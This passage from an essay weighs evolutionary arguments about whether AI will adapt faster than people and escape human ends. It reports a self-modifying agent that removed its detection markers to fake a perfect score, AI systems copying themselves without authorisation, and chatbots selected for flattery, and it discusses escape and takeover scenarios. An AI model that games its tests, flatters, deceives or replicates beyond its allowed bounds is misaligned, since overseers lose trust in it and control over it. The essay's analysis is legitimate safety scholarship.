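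With selection alone, no lineage changes its behaviour, and the population adapts only because the well-adapted lineage outgrows the other one. While the well-adapted lineage is rare, its faster growth makes little difference to the population, so there is a long delay at the start. If nobody has the right behaviour to begin with, the population never adapts, because the model leaves out mutation.

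With inherited learning, the badly adapted lineage also closes a fixed fraction of its gap each generation and passes the improvement on. Lo and Zhao call this Lamarckian evolution, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. A weightlifter's children are not born with his muscles, but people can teach others their improvements, so Perreault uses the same word for culture.

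The third way is self-directed search, which Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution. In each generation, the agent produces several variants of its behaviour. Each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to a maximum that depends on the problem's difficulty. An outside evaluator picks the best variant, and the agent then continues learning from that variant. The agent also decides how many variants to produce, so it partly controls how fast it adapts.

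Lo and Zhao ran 200,000 simulations in which the best behaviour changed from 0.4 to 0.6. At the start, one individual in 10,000 had the new behaviour. Learning closed 10 per cent of the gap each generation, and a single variant could close at most half of it.

| Way of adapting | What can change | Generations until regret falls to 1 per cent of its starting level |
|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | Only the relative sizes of the lineages | About 145 |
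| Selection and inherited learning | The inherited behaviour too | About 22 |
| Self-directed search, one variant | The behaviour, through search and learning | 6.2 |
| Self-directed search, ten variants | The same | 3.9 |

This order does not always hold. Lo and Zhao prove that inherited learning has a higher long-run adaptation rate than selection alone, and self-directed search a higher rate still, if λ > 1 − e^(−Δ). Here λ is the fraction of the gap that learning closes in each generation, and Δ is the growth regret of the old behaviour in the new environment. The same order applies to the average time needed to adapt if the target is strict enough. In the example with 0.8 and 0.5, Δ is 0.19, so learning has to close more than about 17.5 per cent of the gap in each generation.

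The condition is needed because slow learning can hinder selection. As the badly adapted lineage improves, the better one loses its advantage and stops spreading. The population then reaches the target only once the learners catch up. In the simulations, when learning closed only 1 per cent of the gap in each generation, the population took 223 generations to reach the target, compared with 145 under selection alone.

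### What more search can and cannot do

Producing more variants always speeds up adaptation in the model, but each extra variant helps less than the last. If a single variant could close the whole gap, n variants increase the adaptation rate by 2 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), so ten variants add about 5.9 to the rate and a hundred add about 10.4. If each variant can close only part of the gap, the gain has an upper limit. In the simulations, going from ten variants to twenty saved only about a fifth of a generation.

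An agent that uses resources on each variant should therefore stop producing them at some point. Suppose each variant takes a twentieth of the resources of a round of learning, and learning closes 10 per cent of the gap. The agent then uses the fewest resources by trying nine variants if one of them could close the whole gap, but only three if it could close a fifth of it. On a hard enough problem, it uses the fewest by trying none. In this model, a problem is hard when even lucky attempts achieve little, so harder problems justify fewer variants, contrary to the common intuition that they deserve more effort.

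Lo and Zhao give a recent example of search with little concern for cost. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. According to the company, about 10,000 AI agents worked in parallel and shared their findings. They reached the proposed solution in about 88 hours and needed another 17 to write it out and check it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof.

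Now suppose the evaluator in the model is wrong. The best behaviour is still 0.8, but the evaluator gives the highest scores to variants close to 0.3. A lineage that starts at 0.5 then moves towards 0.3, and its true growth regret rises from 0.19 to about 0.53. Its score still improves in every generation, and producing more variants only gets it to the wrong behaviour sooner.

Selection can correct the error if some lineage still has the right behaviour, because that lineage will eventually outgrow the others. The correction is slowest when the wrong target is close to the right one, since the better lineage then has only a small advantage. A population could therefore keep following a slightly flawed test for longer than a badly flawed one.

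The Darwin Gödel Machine is a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code and keep the versions that score well. Lo and Zhao report that one version achieved a perfect score by removing the markers researchers used to detect whether it had only pretended to use its tools. This adaptation improved the agent's score but left anyone who wanted an honest programming assistant worse off.

For premise 3, this means that a claim about adaptation has to specify what the machine is adapting to. A proof checker is an almost perfect evaluator because the proofs it accepts are valid. Few of the things that people want from a school or a court can be tested that way. Fast search will therefore give machines a bigger advantage in mathematics and programming than in work where nobody can easily tell a good result from a bad one.

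The theorem ranks three ways of adapting, and people use all of them, so it does not rank machines above people. Plant breeders, for example, grow thousands of seedlings and keep a few. Trying out actions in imagination, as on Burhoe's erasable blackboard, is self-directed search. A machine might produce more variants or learn more from each one, but that has to be measured and can't be derived from the theorem.

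The theorem also doesn't specify how long a generation lasts. Perreault assumes 20 years for people. For AI systems, Lo and Zhao count one cycle of improvement as a generation, which may take months for a large model and minutes for an agent that edits its own program. If machines have much shorter generations, they can adapt faster in calendar time even if they adapt less per generation. But testing more variants takes more time unless the machine can test them all at once.

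Lo and Zhao also assume that every attempt to learn or search moves towards the target, and that the system gets no better at improving itself. The first assumption makes adaptation look easier than it is, because many real experiments make things worse. The second leaves out the possibility that worries many people most, that each improvement makes the next one easier. The model contains no people except whoever sets the evaluator's target, though Lo and Zhao have written a separate paper on interactions between humans and machines.

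### Measurements of AI progress

The best-known measurements of AI progress come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, many of which involve programming. It then finds the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, and calls this the system's time horizon. A system with a time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the system itself takes.

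By this measure, progress has been very fast. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR (2026) estimated in January that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

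In Perreault's unit, that is about 1.9 million darwins, roughly three times the fastest rate in his sample, which came from iron and steel arrowheads in Saskatchewan. But the comparison favors AI, because an arrowhead can only get so long before it stops being useful, whereas a measure of performance has no such limit. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a rate of about 350,000 darwins, and nobody takes this to mean that chips were adapting by themselves. The AI record also covers only a few years, and short records tend to give high rates.

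The time horizon also depends on METR's choice of tasks. When METR introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for the much newer GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. The estimated doubling time shortened from 165 days to 131. The measure is weakest for the most capable systems. METR warns that it cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its present tasks, and it tests some new models late or not at all.

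The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because of how companies have been expanding reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system tries tasks and receives scores. A company can increase this training many times over while it uses a small part of the company's computing power, but once it uses a large part, it can grow only as fast as total computing power.

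METR's time horizon is based on how well a new model does on a fixed set of tasks. Even if measured perfectly, it would not show how quickly an existing system recovers when its surroundings change, which is what an adaptation rate measures.

### Learning after training

A person who starts a new job keeps learning at work, but an AI model mostly stops learning when its training ends. Users can give it new information in a conversation, and it will often use that information well, but its weights stay the same. It won't have the information in the next conversation unless the user or the software around the model has saved it and supplies it again.

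Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, argues that a basic weakness of current AI is its complete inability to combine new knowledge with what it already has. If engineers train a neural network on one task and then on another, the second round of training changes the weights that the first task depended on, and performance on the first task collapses. Many researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Erden prefers "destructive adaptation" because the new learning destroys the old.

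That conclusion is too strong. Erden himself explains that the loss does not occur if engineers train the network on both tasks together or mix old examples with new ones. He considers this impractical for a robot that meets millions of situations in its life, because it would have to store and revisit ever more of its past. But a company that trains a new model every few months can reuse its old training data. His objection therefore applies much better to a single machine out in the world than to an AI lineage.

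The difference between one system and a lineage matters a great deal for premise 3. If a manufacturer recalls a faulty kettle, a shop assistant might hear about it in the morning and by lunchtime be warning customers without having to think about it. A chatbot on the shop's website will keep recommending the kettle until somebody adds the recall to its instructions. Every copy of the chatbot, in every branch and language, then gives the warning at once, while the chain's other shop assistants each have to read the memo, and some will not.

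In Lo and Zhao's model, λ combines how much an individual learns with how faithfully its descendants inherit what it learned. People learn well but pass on what they learn poorly. AI systems are nearly the reverse, because a copy inherits everything but a model in use adds nothing to its weights until somebody retrains it. The overall comparison depends on how often companies retrain their systems and how much of the systems' experience they use, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

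Software can get around part of the problem. If an agent keeps notes in a file, it and other agents can read them the next day. The agent then learns much as an office with good files does. The notes only help if the agent finds the right one at the right time, and nobody can write down everything an experienced nurse or mechanic knows.

### Whose adaptation it is

If most improvement happens between one model and the next, it matters who does the improving. People still raise the money, build the data centres, decide what the next model should be good at and choose which version to release. In the breeder scenario, in which people decide which systems to copy, a better system shows what people can do as much as what the system can do. Some researchers go further and regard AI as a cultural technology, like writing or printing.

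In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its AI, Claude, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Work that Claude "led" could still involve human supervision, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. Outsiders cannot easily check such an estimate, and a firm that sells AI may benefit from a high one.

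Anthropic has also reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. The two findings are compatible. If the work led by Claude took no time at all, and the remaining 74 per cent continued at its old speed, one task after another, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Researchers may also have to wait for the same experiments to run on the same computers, however quickly an AI system can suggest new ones.

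METR estimates that time horizons doubled every 131 days from 2023 to the start of 2026. At the end of that period, Claude was leading less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's research, by the company's own measure. If other companies resembled Anthropic, then the fastest well-documented progress in AI happened mostly under human leadership. AI systems helped by writing code and producing training data.

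Lo and Zhao's paper shows how hard it can be to divide credit between people and machines, since both advanced the theory of adaptation. Lo and Zhao state that the idea and the framework were theirs alone. ChatGPT and Claude checked and extended the model, derived several of the mathematical results, searched the literature and prepared drafts, which Lo and Zhao reviewed and edited.

In premise 3, Burhoe treated machines and human culture as separate and asked which adapted faster. But at present the faster side consists of AI systems and a few thousand specialists working together, and those specialists are part of human culture. Nobody has measured how fast the systems would adapt without them. If the engineers stopped work tomorrow, existing models would keep running for a while, but there would be nobody to repair the data centres or begin the next large training run.

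That is a real objection to the premise as Burhoe stated it, but it is only partly reassuring. A school whose homework assignments no longer work because of a new chatbot has the same problem whether an engineer or another AI system made the chatbot. The speed of one small part of human culture does not help the slower parts, and may lengthen the delay that sociologists call cultural lag. The division of labour between engineers and AI could also shift quickly. The share of the research that Claude led rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months, and if it continued to rise, the engineers' contribution would become a weaker reason for calling the speed human.

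## Whether selection among machines would turn them away from human ends

A machine could adapt faster than people and still serve them, just as a sheepdog may learn its way around a new field before the farmer does and still work for the farmer. Premise 4, that whatever adapts faster takes the leading place, therefore needs a reason to expect competition among machines to favour traits that reduce people's influence. Several researchers have tried to give one since 2023.

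### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, started the present debate with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- AI systems will meet the three conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and unequal copying.
- Competition between companies and between states will weaken people's deliberate control over which systems spread, so natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development.
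- Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Cooperation does evolve, for example among ants, but AI development lacks the circumstances that favour it.
- The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish, and people could lose control of the future.

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" when it increases a system's own spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the system has intentions. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because a lioness without young cubs is more ready to mate. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would soon disappear, since the killers would leave more offspring.

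Hendrycks expects competition to favor companies that tell their AI agents "don't get caught breaking the law" over those that tell them "don't break the law". Suppose two freight companies let AI agents plan their deliveries, one under each rule. The agents do the same thing on most days, but the one with the looser rule has a few extra options, such as falsifying drivers' rest hours, and over a year it delivers more for less money. Other companies then copy it. The scrupulous company may have built an excellent system and still lose its customers, so it isn't enough for some developers to make their systems safe.

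The example works only if inspectors usually miss the falsified hours. If they catch most offenders and the fines are heavy, the honest agent spreads instead. Hendrycks supports his general claim with an equation that George Price, a population geneticist, published in 1970, and the equation leaves both outcomes open. Let z be a system's tendency to serve its own spread at people's expense, w the number of copies it leaves, and w̄ the average number of copies. Then

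change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄.

The covariance is positive if more selfish systems leave more copies and negative if they leave fewer. The other term covers differences between a system and its successors, such as those introduced when engineers retrain a model to remove an unwanted behavior. The equation doesn't require either term to be positive, and their signs depend on what customers, inspectors and engineers reward.

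Hendrycks's definition of selfishness also makes his conclusion easier to reach. He says that an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a restatement he wrote with colleagues, extends the term to AI systems that help people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. By this standard, a spreadsheet that replaced clerks was also selfish. The definition suits the subject of displacement, because people can lose influence to machines that do exactly what their owners ordered. But evidence that such machines spread does not show that machines will lie or resist being switched off.

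### Evolvable AI

In April 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published another evolutionary warning, *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*. Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, wrote it with the AI researcher Luc Steels and Szathmáry, the biologist who had described the major transitions. They call AI evolvable if its components, its learning rules and the conditions of its use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They think this threshold may matter more than human-level intelligence, because something simple can exploit something more intelligent. The rabies virus, for example, has no brain but changes the behaviour of infected mammals in ways that help it spread.

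Müller and colleagues distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people decide which systems to copy, from an ecosystem scenario, in which systems spread through open competition that nobody controls. Engineers have bred programs since the 1960s. A recent method called EvoPrompt breeds the instructions that people give to language models by producing variants and keeping those that work better. Müller and colleagues consider catastrophe less likely while people remain the breeders. Unlike Hendrycks, they do not claim that AI systems are already evolving by natural selection.

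Müller and colleagues draw their evidence about ecosystems partly from simulated worlds. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes one, Tierra, which Tom Ray designed more than thirty years ago. In it, self-replicating programs competed for memory and processing time, and nobody set them a goal. Some became parasites that dropped the resource-intensive instructions for copying and used a neighbour's instead. Their hosts evolved resistance, and then parasites of the parasites appeared. The researchers conclude that selfish behaviour is the default wherever multiplication, heredity, variation and selection combine in an ecosystem.

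*Tapes Together Strong* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this default is universal. In its simulations, programs with limited energy had to evolve both copying and social behaviour from scratch, yet they developed and kept strategies that did not destroy other programs. This held even when they had to earn their energy by solving tasks together. But the simulations included no people, so they don't show whether machines that spare one another would also spare humans. Cooperation within a group does not always extend to outsiders, as when honeybees that cooperate within their own hive take honey from a weaker one.

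Müller and colleagues think AI could also evolve faster than organisms because it need not wait for lucky mutations. A system can pass on what it has learned, for example in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers can attach to another copy of the same model. It can also borrow ready-made parts. Bacteria often acquire drug resistance by taking up a gene that evolved in a quite different species. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, a language model could do something similar by predicting which function it needs to survive and copy itself, then finding code that performs it. A program that needed to move between servers would not have to evolve a way of doing so, since public code libraries already contain many.

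*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports that an efficient self-replicating system would sooner or later divert resources vital to people. It calls for centralised human control over the copying of AI systems and says that this control "needs to be absolute and complete". The proposed measures include requiring human approval before a system can deploy itself and recording where each model's parts came from.

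### Why partial control might fail

Müller and colleagues call for complete control by analogy with antibiotic resistance. Suppose a patient carries a billion bacteria, of which a thousand are resistant, and each dose kills 99.9 per cent of the others. After one dose, about a million ordinary bacteria remain, and the resistant ones are still only about 0.1 per cent of the total. After a second dose, there are about a thousand of each. After a third, about one ordinary bacterium remains among a thousand resistant ones. The treatment has killed almost all the bacteria, but it no longer works on those that are left. Similarly, a search that found 999 in every 1,000 runaway AI systems might leave the ones best at hiding.

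Antibiotic resistance is a good guide to AI systems that already copy themselves outside human control, but it is of little use for understanding how they would get there. Bacteria divide without anyone's help, and in such numbers that one-in-a-million mutants are nearly always present. A company's model stays in a file until a person or program runs or copies it, and if the company deletes a rejected version, nothing is left to multiply. The comparison also understates one danger, because a bacterium cannot examine an antibiotic and work out a way around it, while a capable AI agent might do something like that within hours.

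Complete control would be hard to achieve. *Robot Evolution*, an earlier paper on the ethics of evolving robots, proposed building all robot offspring in one or a few centres, which could limit their numbers, test them and shut down reproduction altogether. That could work for robots because they need manufactured parts such as motors, but a copy of an AI model's weights needs only storage space. Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and they cannot recall copies people have already made. Central control could cover future systems, but whoever exercised it would also have great power to decide whose ends those systems served.

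### The case for domestication

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had already answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). They accept that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but argue that the result depends on who controls reproduction. The more people use foresight to direct the process, the less it resembles the natural selection that shaped lions. Companies, customers and regulators mostly want helpful and obedient AI, so Boudry and Friederich expect selection to favor those traits.

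Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* explains that breeders turned the descendants of wolves into animals that people trust near small children by selecting ruthlessly against aggression. People often put down a dog that attacks someone, or at least stop it from breeding. Pit bulls and other dogs bred to fight animals show that breeders get the traits they select for, gentle or not.

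Müller and colleagues reply that breeders never had to select animals for the capacity that gives humans control over them. A cow that gives more milk is no harder to pen in. But developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which is what lets people manage animals stronger than themselves. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that programmers have bred chess computers for cognitive ability for decades, and that these now beat every grandmaster but have become no harder to control.

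The chess example shows that a machine can far exceed people at something without acquiring a wish to dominate them. It shows little about control, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent with access to a company's email and bank account can affect whether anyone stops it. The dog comparison fails for a similar reason, since dogs don't understand what breeders are looking for and an AI system might understand what its developers want. Dogs also reproduce slowly, so one bad litter affects few people, whereas a company can send a flawed model to millions of customers in a day.

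*Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have escaped human management, finds that domestication is not always a one-way process. House cats were never fully domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. They kill a great many birds, but they have not taken power from people. Uncontrolled reproduction endangers people only if it spreads traits that are dangerous to them.

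### Many breeders

Müller and colleagues also object that nobody is in sole charge of breeding AI, which they think makes the process look "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Users, hobbyists and competitors modify published models and copy the versions they like. Even if a company selects for obedience, an online platform may select for whatever keeps people watching, and criminals may select for skill at breaking into computers.

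Boudry responds that domestication has nearly always worked this way. Thousands of medieval farmers produced their regions' crops without a central plan, by deciding which seed to keep. He thinks many breeders with different tastes make it less likely that all AI will evolve in the same direction. That is right when their tastes differ. People who wanted hunting dogs, herding dogs and lapdogs bred very different animals. But a game company, a news site and a shop may all want their customers' attention, and could end up with systems that are good at holding it.

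The two sides would describe some of the same facts differently. When criminals or advertisers shape a system, Boudry blames the people who wanted the trait, much as he blames tobacco companies for addictive cigarettes. *Real-World Robot Evolution* classifies systems more precisely, by whether humans are involved in selection and whether they are involved in reproduction, which gives four combinations.

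| | People do the selecting | People do not do the selecting |
|---|---|---|
| People help with the copying | Dog breeds; a model that a company tests and releases | Trading software that a firm automatically runs on more computers whenever it makes money |
| Copying needs no help from people | Weeds in a field that farmers weed by hand | The programs in Tierra |

The trading software shows where Boudry and Hendrycks differ. Boudry could call it domesticated, because it makes the money its owners want. Hendrycks could call the process natural selection, because nobody examines how the software makes that money. If the profitable versions were manipulating a market, that trait would spread even though no one had examined or chosen it. Premise 4 depends on whether anyone can notice and object.

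### How close uncontrolled copying is

In 2026 Boudry condensed his reply into a PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered that July in *Reply to Boudry*. By then both sides agreed that uncontrolled Darwinian evolution of AI would be dangerous, and Boudry supported a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They disagreed about how soon such evolution could happen.

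In their PNAS paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objects that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in bats and other animals for a very long time, whereas people have controlled the breeding of AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues reply that he misunderstood them, and that they meant scientists already knew the routes by which animal diseases reach people and stricter rules could have constrained those routes. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped all the routes, since many epidemiologists had expected the next pandemic to be influenza.

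Müller and colleagues also cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves, sometimes without authorisation and by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this did not result from evolution. For evolution to begin, the copies would have to keep running, make further copies that differed from them, and continue for many generations while people tried to stop them. The studies bear on the first of these steps and make it harder to dismiss uncontrolled copying as a remote possibility, but they do not show that a lineage could last.

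Boudry finds it plausible that some AI will eventually escape, by accident or because somebody releases it. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that obedient AI systems could hunt down the escaped ones. He admits that humans set a worrying precedent by driving several large Ice Age animals to extinction, though those animals had no clever allies. But if only machines could protect people from other machines, people would depend on their protectors and, in practice, could not safely switch them off.

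The dispute about timing affects what governments should do. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry answers that the same principle held back nuclear power and vitamin-enriched rice, leading to deaths and poorer health, though he allows that irreversible catastrophes may deserve special treatment. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable criteria instead.

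### What a breeder can see

Even in the breeder scenario, Müller and colleagues expect mistakes, because people will have to judge complicated AI systems by their behaviour. They call such testing "phenotypic", after the biological term for an organism's observable traits, and they think it will miss rare disasters. Arithmetic supports them. Suppose a system fails catastrophically at random once in every 100,000 tasks. A company that tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If customers then give the system a million tasks a day, it fails about ten times a day. The company would need roughly 300,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one failure, and no number of tests would reveal a failure that occurred only in situations they left out.

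Boudry points out that dog breeders also judged dogs by behaviour and appearance for thousands of years, knowing nothing about genes. He accepts that the method carries some risk. The risk was tolerable with dogs because a rare failure meant one dangerous animal, and the owner could deal with it before it had puppies. With AI, identical copies may be doing the same job in thousands of places.

Selection by appearance can also produce impostors. Farmers in Asia have long weeded their rice paddies by hand, pulling up the barnyard grass they recognize and leaving any that looks like rice to set seed. Although the farmers wanted only rice, their weeding bred a form of the grass that resembles young rice so closely that experienced weeders miss it.

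The comparison with barnyard grass is limited, because the grass sows itself while a company controls which models it keeps. But a developer that discards every version it catches cheating is also weeding. It builds the next generation from the versions that did not cheat and any whose cheating it missed. Weeding still helps if most cheating is easy to catch. Whether it continues to help depends on the quality of the tests, and especially on whether developers can examine a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

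### Whether deception needs evolution

Müller and colleagues worry about deception because a system that misleads people can gain leverage over them, and might use that leverage to get the means to copy itself. They consider the danger the same whether the deception evolved or came from training. Boudry doubts that present systems deceive anyone in the relevant sense. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of deception, so a model given a story about a scheming machine will continue it with more scheming. He compares this with a chatbot that declares its love because the conversation has become a romance.

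He argues that deception in biology benefits the deceiver. A moth whose markings fool birds leaves more offspring, even though it doesn't know it is deceiving them. A deployed language model gets no such benefit, because its future copies do not depend on whether it fooled a particular user. When a company notices that a model misleads people, it usually retrains the model, which selects against the trait.

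The origin of a false answer matters little to the person who acts on it, but it matters more for what happens next. Deception that merely continues a story should stop when the story changes, whereas deception that helps a system spread should become more common and harder to remove. So Boudry's distinction is useful, but it is not the same as the distinction between human breeding and uncontrolled evolution.

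Boudry classes the Darwin Gödel Machine as domesticated because researchers choose the tests that decide which of its agents have descendants. Yet it produced the agent that, as Lo and Zhao recount, hid its pretence to get a perfect score. A higher score helps an agent to leave descendants, so concealment could benefit it in just the way Boudry says deception must. The researchers did catch it, and one case does not amount to thousands of generations of selection. But nobody wanted this behaviour, and it appeared even though humans controlled the selection.

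### Selection for pleasing people

A more optimistic view is that the breeding will succeed and will typically produce flatterers. Francis Heylighen, who studies evolution and cybernetics in Brussels, argued for this view in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026). He explains that living things must constantly maintain themselves or die, and that natural selection has given them internal signals of what helps or harms their survival. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Fear, ambition and the desire to dominate rivals come from such signals. An AI system has no comparable stake in anything. If the electricity fails, it stops and does not try to restore the supply.

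Heylighen adds that people select technologies for their usefulness, so AI tends to be submissive and eager to please rather than power-seeking. This is a good argument against expecting AI to want power simply because it reasons as people do. It is weaker against Hendrycks, whose argument requires only that AI have traits that help it spread, not that it want anything. Hendrycks expects these traits to include "only appearing useful", which describes flattery well. The behaviour that Heylighen regards as the opposite of selfish is therefore selfish by Hendrycks's definition.

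Heylighen recognises that flattery can hurt people. Chatbots have encouraged some users in delusions, and he cites reports of psychosis and suicide. The harm arises because users reward what pleases them at the time. For example, a woman shows two chatbots her plan for a café. One calls it inspired, and the other warns her that the rent will ruin her by March. She rates the first more highly, and if a company trains its next model on such ratings, that model will praise more plans. Heylighen also describes the general rule, Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it their target. In Burhoe's terms, the woman's rating is a lower court's verdict, which the café's results by March could overturn.

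Crops show that selection can work against human interests even when people fully control it. Breeders raised the sugar content of beet and the potency of cannabis because people liked the results, and the plants spread while some of their consumers suffered. Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom. Boudry finds the question misleading, since nobody says that poodles manipulate people by being fluffy, and he regards the harm as a familiar problem of addiction. He is right that beet doesn't intend to manipulate anyone, but his answer implies that people can control the breeding and still produce something bad for them.

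Unlike a sugar beet, which is the same for everyone who eats it, a chatbot can also adjust its answers to each person's hopes and weaknesses. *AI and the coming mental health zombie apocalypse* compares people with sea turtles, which evolved to eat anything that looks like a jellyfish and now choke on plastic bags. People have an equally old habit of treating whatever seems conscious as conscious. The comparison understates the problem with chatbots in one respect, because companies select them partly for how people respond to them, whereas nobody selected plastic bags for looking like jellyfish. A chatbot can also influence what its users think about AI, and so how they will select its successors.

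Developers can correct some of the problems this selection causes. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days, after users complained of its extravagant praise, and said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. People noticed the problem because the praise was absurd. A model that flattered them just enough to be believed would have been hard to detect, and would have drawn fewer complaints and perhaps higher ratings.

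## When machines' dependence on people would protect people

Flattering chatbots spread because companies decide which chatbots to keep partly by how much people approve of them. Samuel Butler saw a reason for hope in this kind of dependence. In his 1863 letter, he wrote that it was "reasonable to suppose that the machines will treat us kindly", since machines needed people as much as people needed farm animals. People had to build them, feed them coal and repair them. If he was right, premise 4 is false for machines that depend on people in this way, because they could adapt much faster than people and still have good reason to keep people flourishing.

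Butler did not rely on the idea himself, because he expected machines to need people only until machines could reproduce themselves. Nine years later, in *Erewhon*, a novel about a country that has destroyed most of its machines, he attributed the same consolation to people resigned to "so dishonourable a future".

His comparison with farm animals also suggests that machines could depend on people without treating them well. A farmer depends on her hens, but hens in crowded cages still lay eggs, so she has a reason to keep them laying and much less reason to give them good lives. Sometimes those who depend on a resource even destroy it. Fishing crews off Newfoundland depended on cod for centuries, but other crews could catch any fish that one crew left in the water, and by the early 1990s the cod had almost gone. Dependence would protect people only if machines that treated them well gained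 something that other machines did not.

### Alignment as insurance

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes one way machines might come to depend on people. As in Lo and Zhao's work on speeds of adaptation, lineages compete, and the one with the highest average logarithm of growth eventually outnumbers the rest. The individuals are copies of an AI model, each running on a fixed amount of computing power. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, roughly three months to a year.

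In each cycle, a copy is either aligned or self-directed. An aligned copy uses a fraction c of its resources to provide a service to people, such as public health work, and the rest to make more copies. A self-directed copy uses all its resources to make more copies. The inherited trait is f, the share of a lineage's copies that are aligned. In a normal cycle, a self-directed copy leaves m successors and an aligned copy leaves m(1 − c), so helping people slows the lineage's growth.

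If one lineage of machines helped people, people might become richer and build more data centres. That lineage would do all the work of helping, but its competitors could use the data centres too, just as a fishing crew that catches fewer cod leaves more for other crews.

Lo and Zhao find a private benefit in the way AI systems fail. Copies in a lineage have the same weights and often use the same infrastructure, so a single flaw or power shortage can stop them all. Such a failure has probability p in each cycle. Afterwards people restore some of the copies, an aligned one with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. People always recognise which copies helped them if s is 1 and are guessing if s is 1/2. The lineage may also be able to restore copies without people, and q is its capacity to do so divided by people's capacity.

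In one of Lo and Zhao's cases, the service takes up 10 per cent of a copy's resources and a failure occurs once in 50 cycles on average. Suppose people's judgement is perfect and the machines cannot restore themselves. A lineage that never helps anyone grows fastest until the first failure, and then nobody restores it. A lineage in which every copy helps loses the least in the failure, but it gives up 10 per cent of its successors in every normal cycle. If only one copy in five helps, the lineage gives up 2 per cent. It loses far more in the failure, but after 50 cycles with one failure it is still about 13 times as large as a lineage that started at the same size and in which every copy helps.

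Helping people therefore works like insurance. The lineage pays a premium in good times and collects when everything fails together. If people give help only after failures, the average logarithm of growth per cycle is

p ln[h(1 − s + q + f(2s − 1))] + (1 − p) ln[m(1 − fc)],

where h is people's capacity to restore a copy. For any s above 1/2, the aligned share that makes this largest is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + q)/(2s − 1),

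with anything below 0 counting as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. The first term is the value of the insurance, which rises when failures are common or the service is cheap. The second term subtracts what a lineage can get without paying, either because people restore self-directed copies by mistake or because the lineage restores its own.

### Two thresholds

Selection favours some alignment only if people are accurate enough and machines are dependent enough. The accuracy s has to exceed

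[(1 − p)c(1 + q) + p]/[(1 − p)c + 2p],

and the lineage's relative capacity to restore itself, q, has to stay below

(2s − 1)p/[(1 − p)c] − (1 − s).

With failures in 2 per cent of cycles and a cost of 10 per cent, people need to be right roughly 85.5 per cent of the time even if the machines cannot restore themselves. If people are never wrong, alignment disappears once q reaches about 0.20. Mistakes and self-restoration also worsen each other's effects, as the aligned shares for this case show.

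| Machines' capacity to restore themselves, relative to people's | People right 100% of the time | 95% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% aligned | 14.6% | 7.8% |
| 0.05 | 15.1% | 9.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.10 | 10.2% | 3.7% | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.4% | 0 | 0 |

Butler expected people to be safe until machines could reproduce on their own. In this case, however, the machines' incentive to help people disappears while people can still restore five times as many copies as the machines can.

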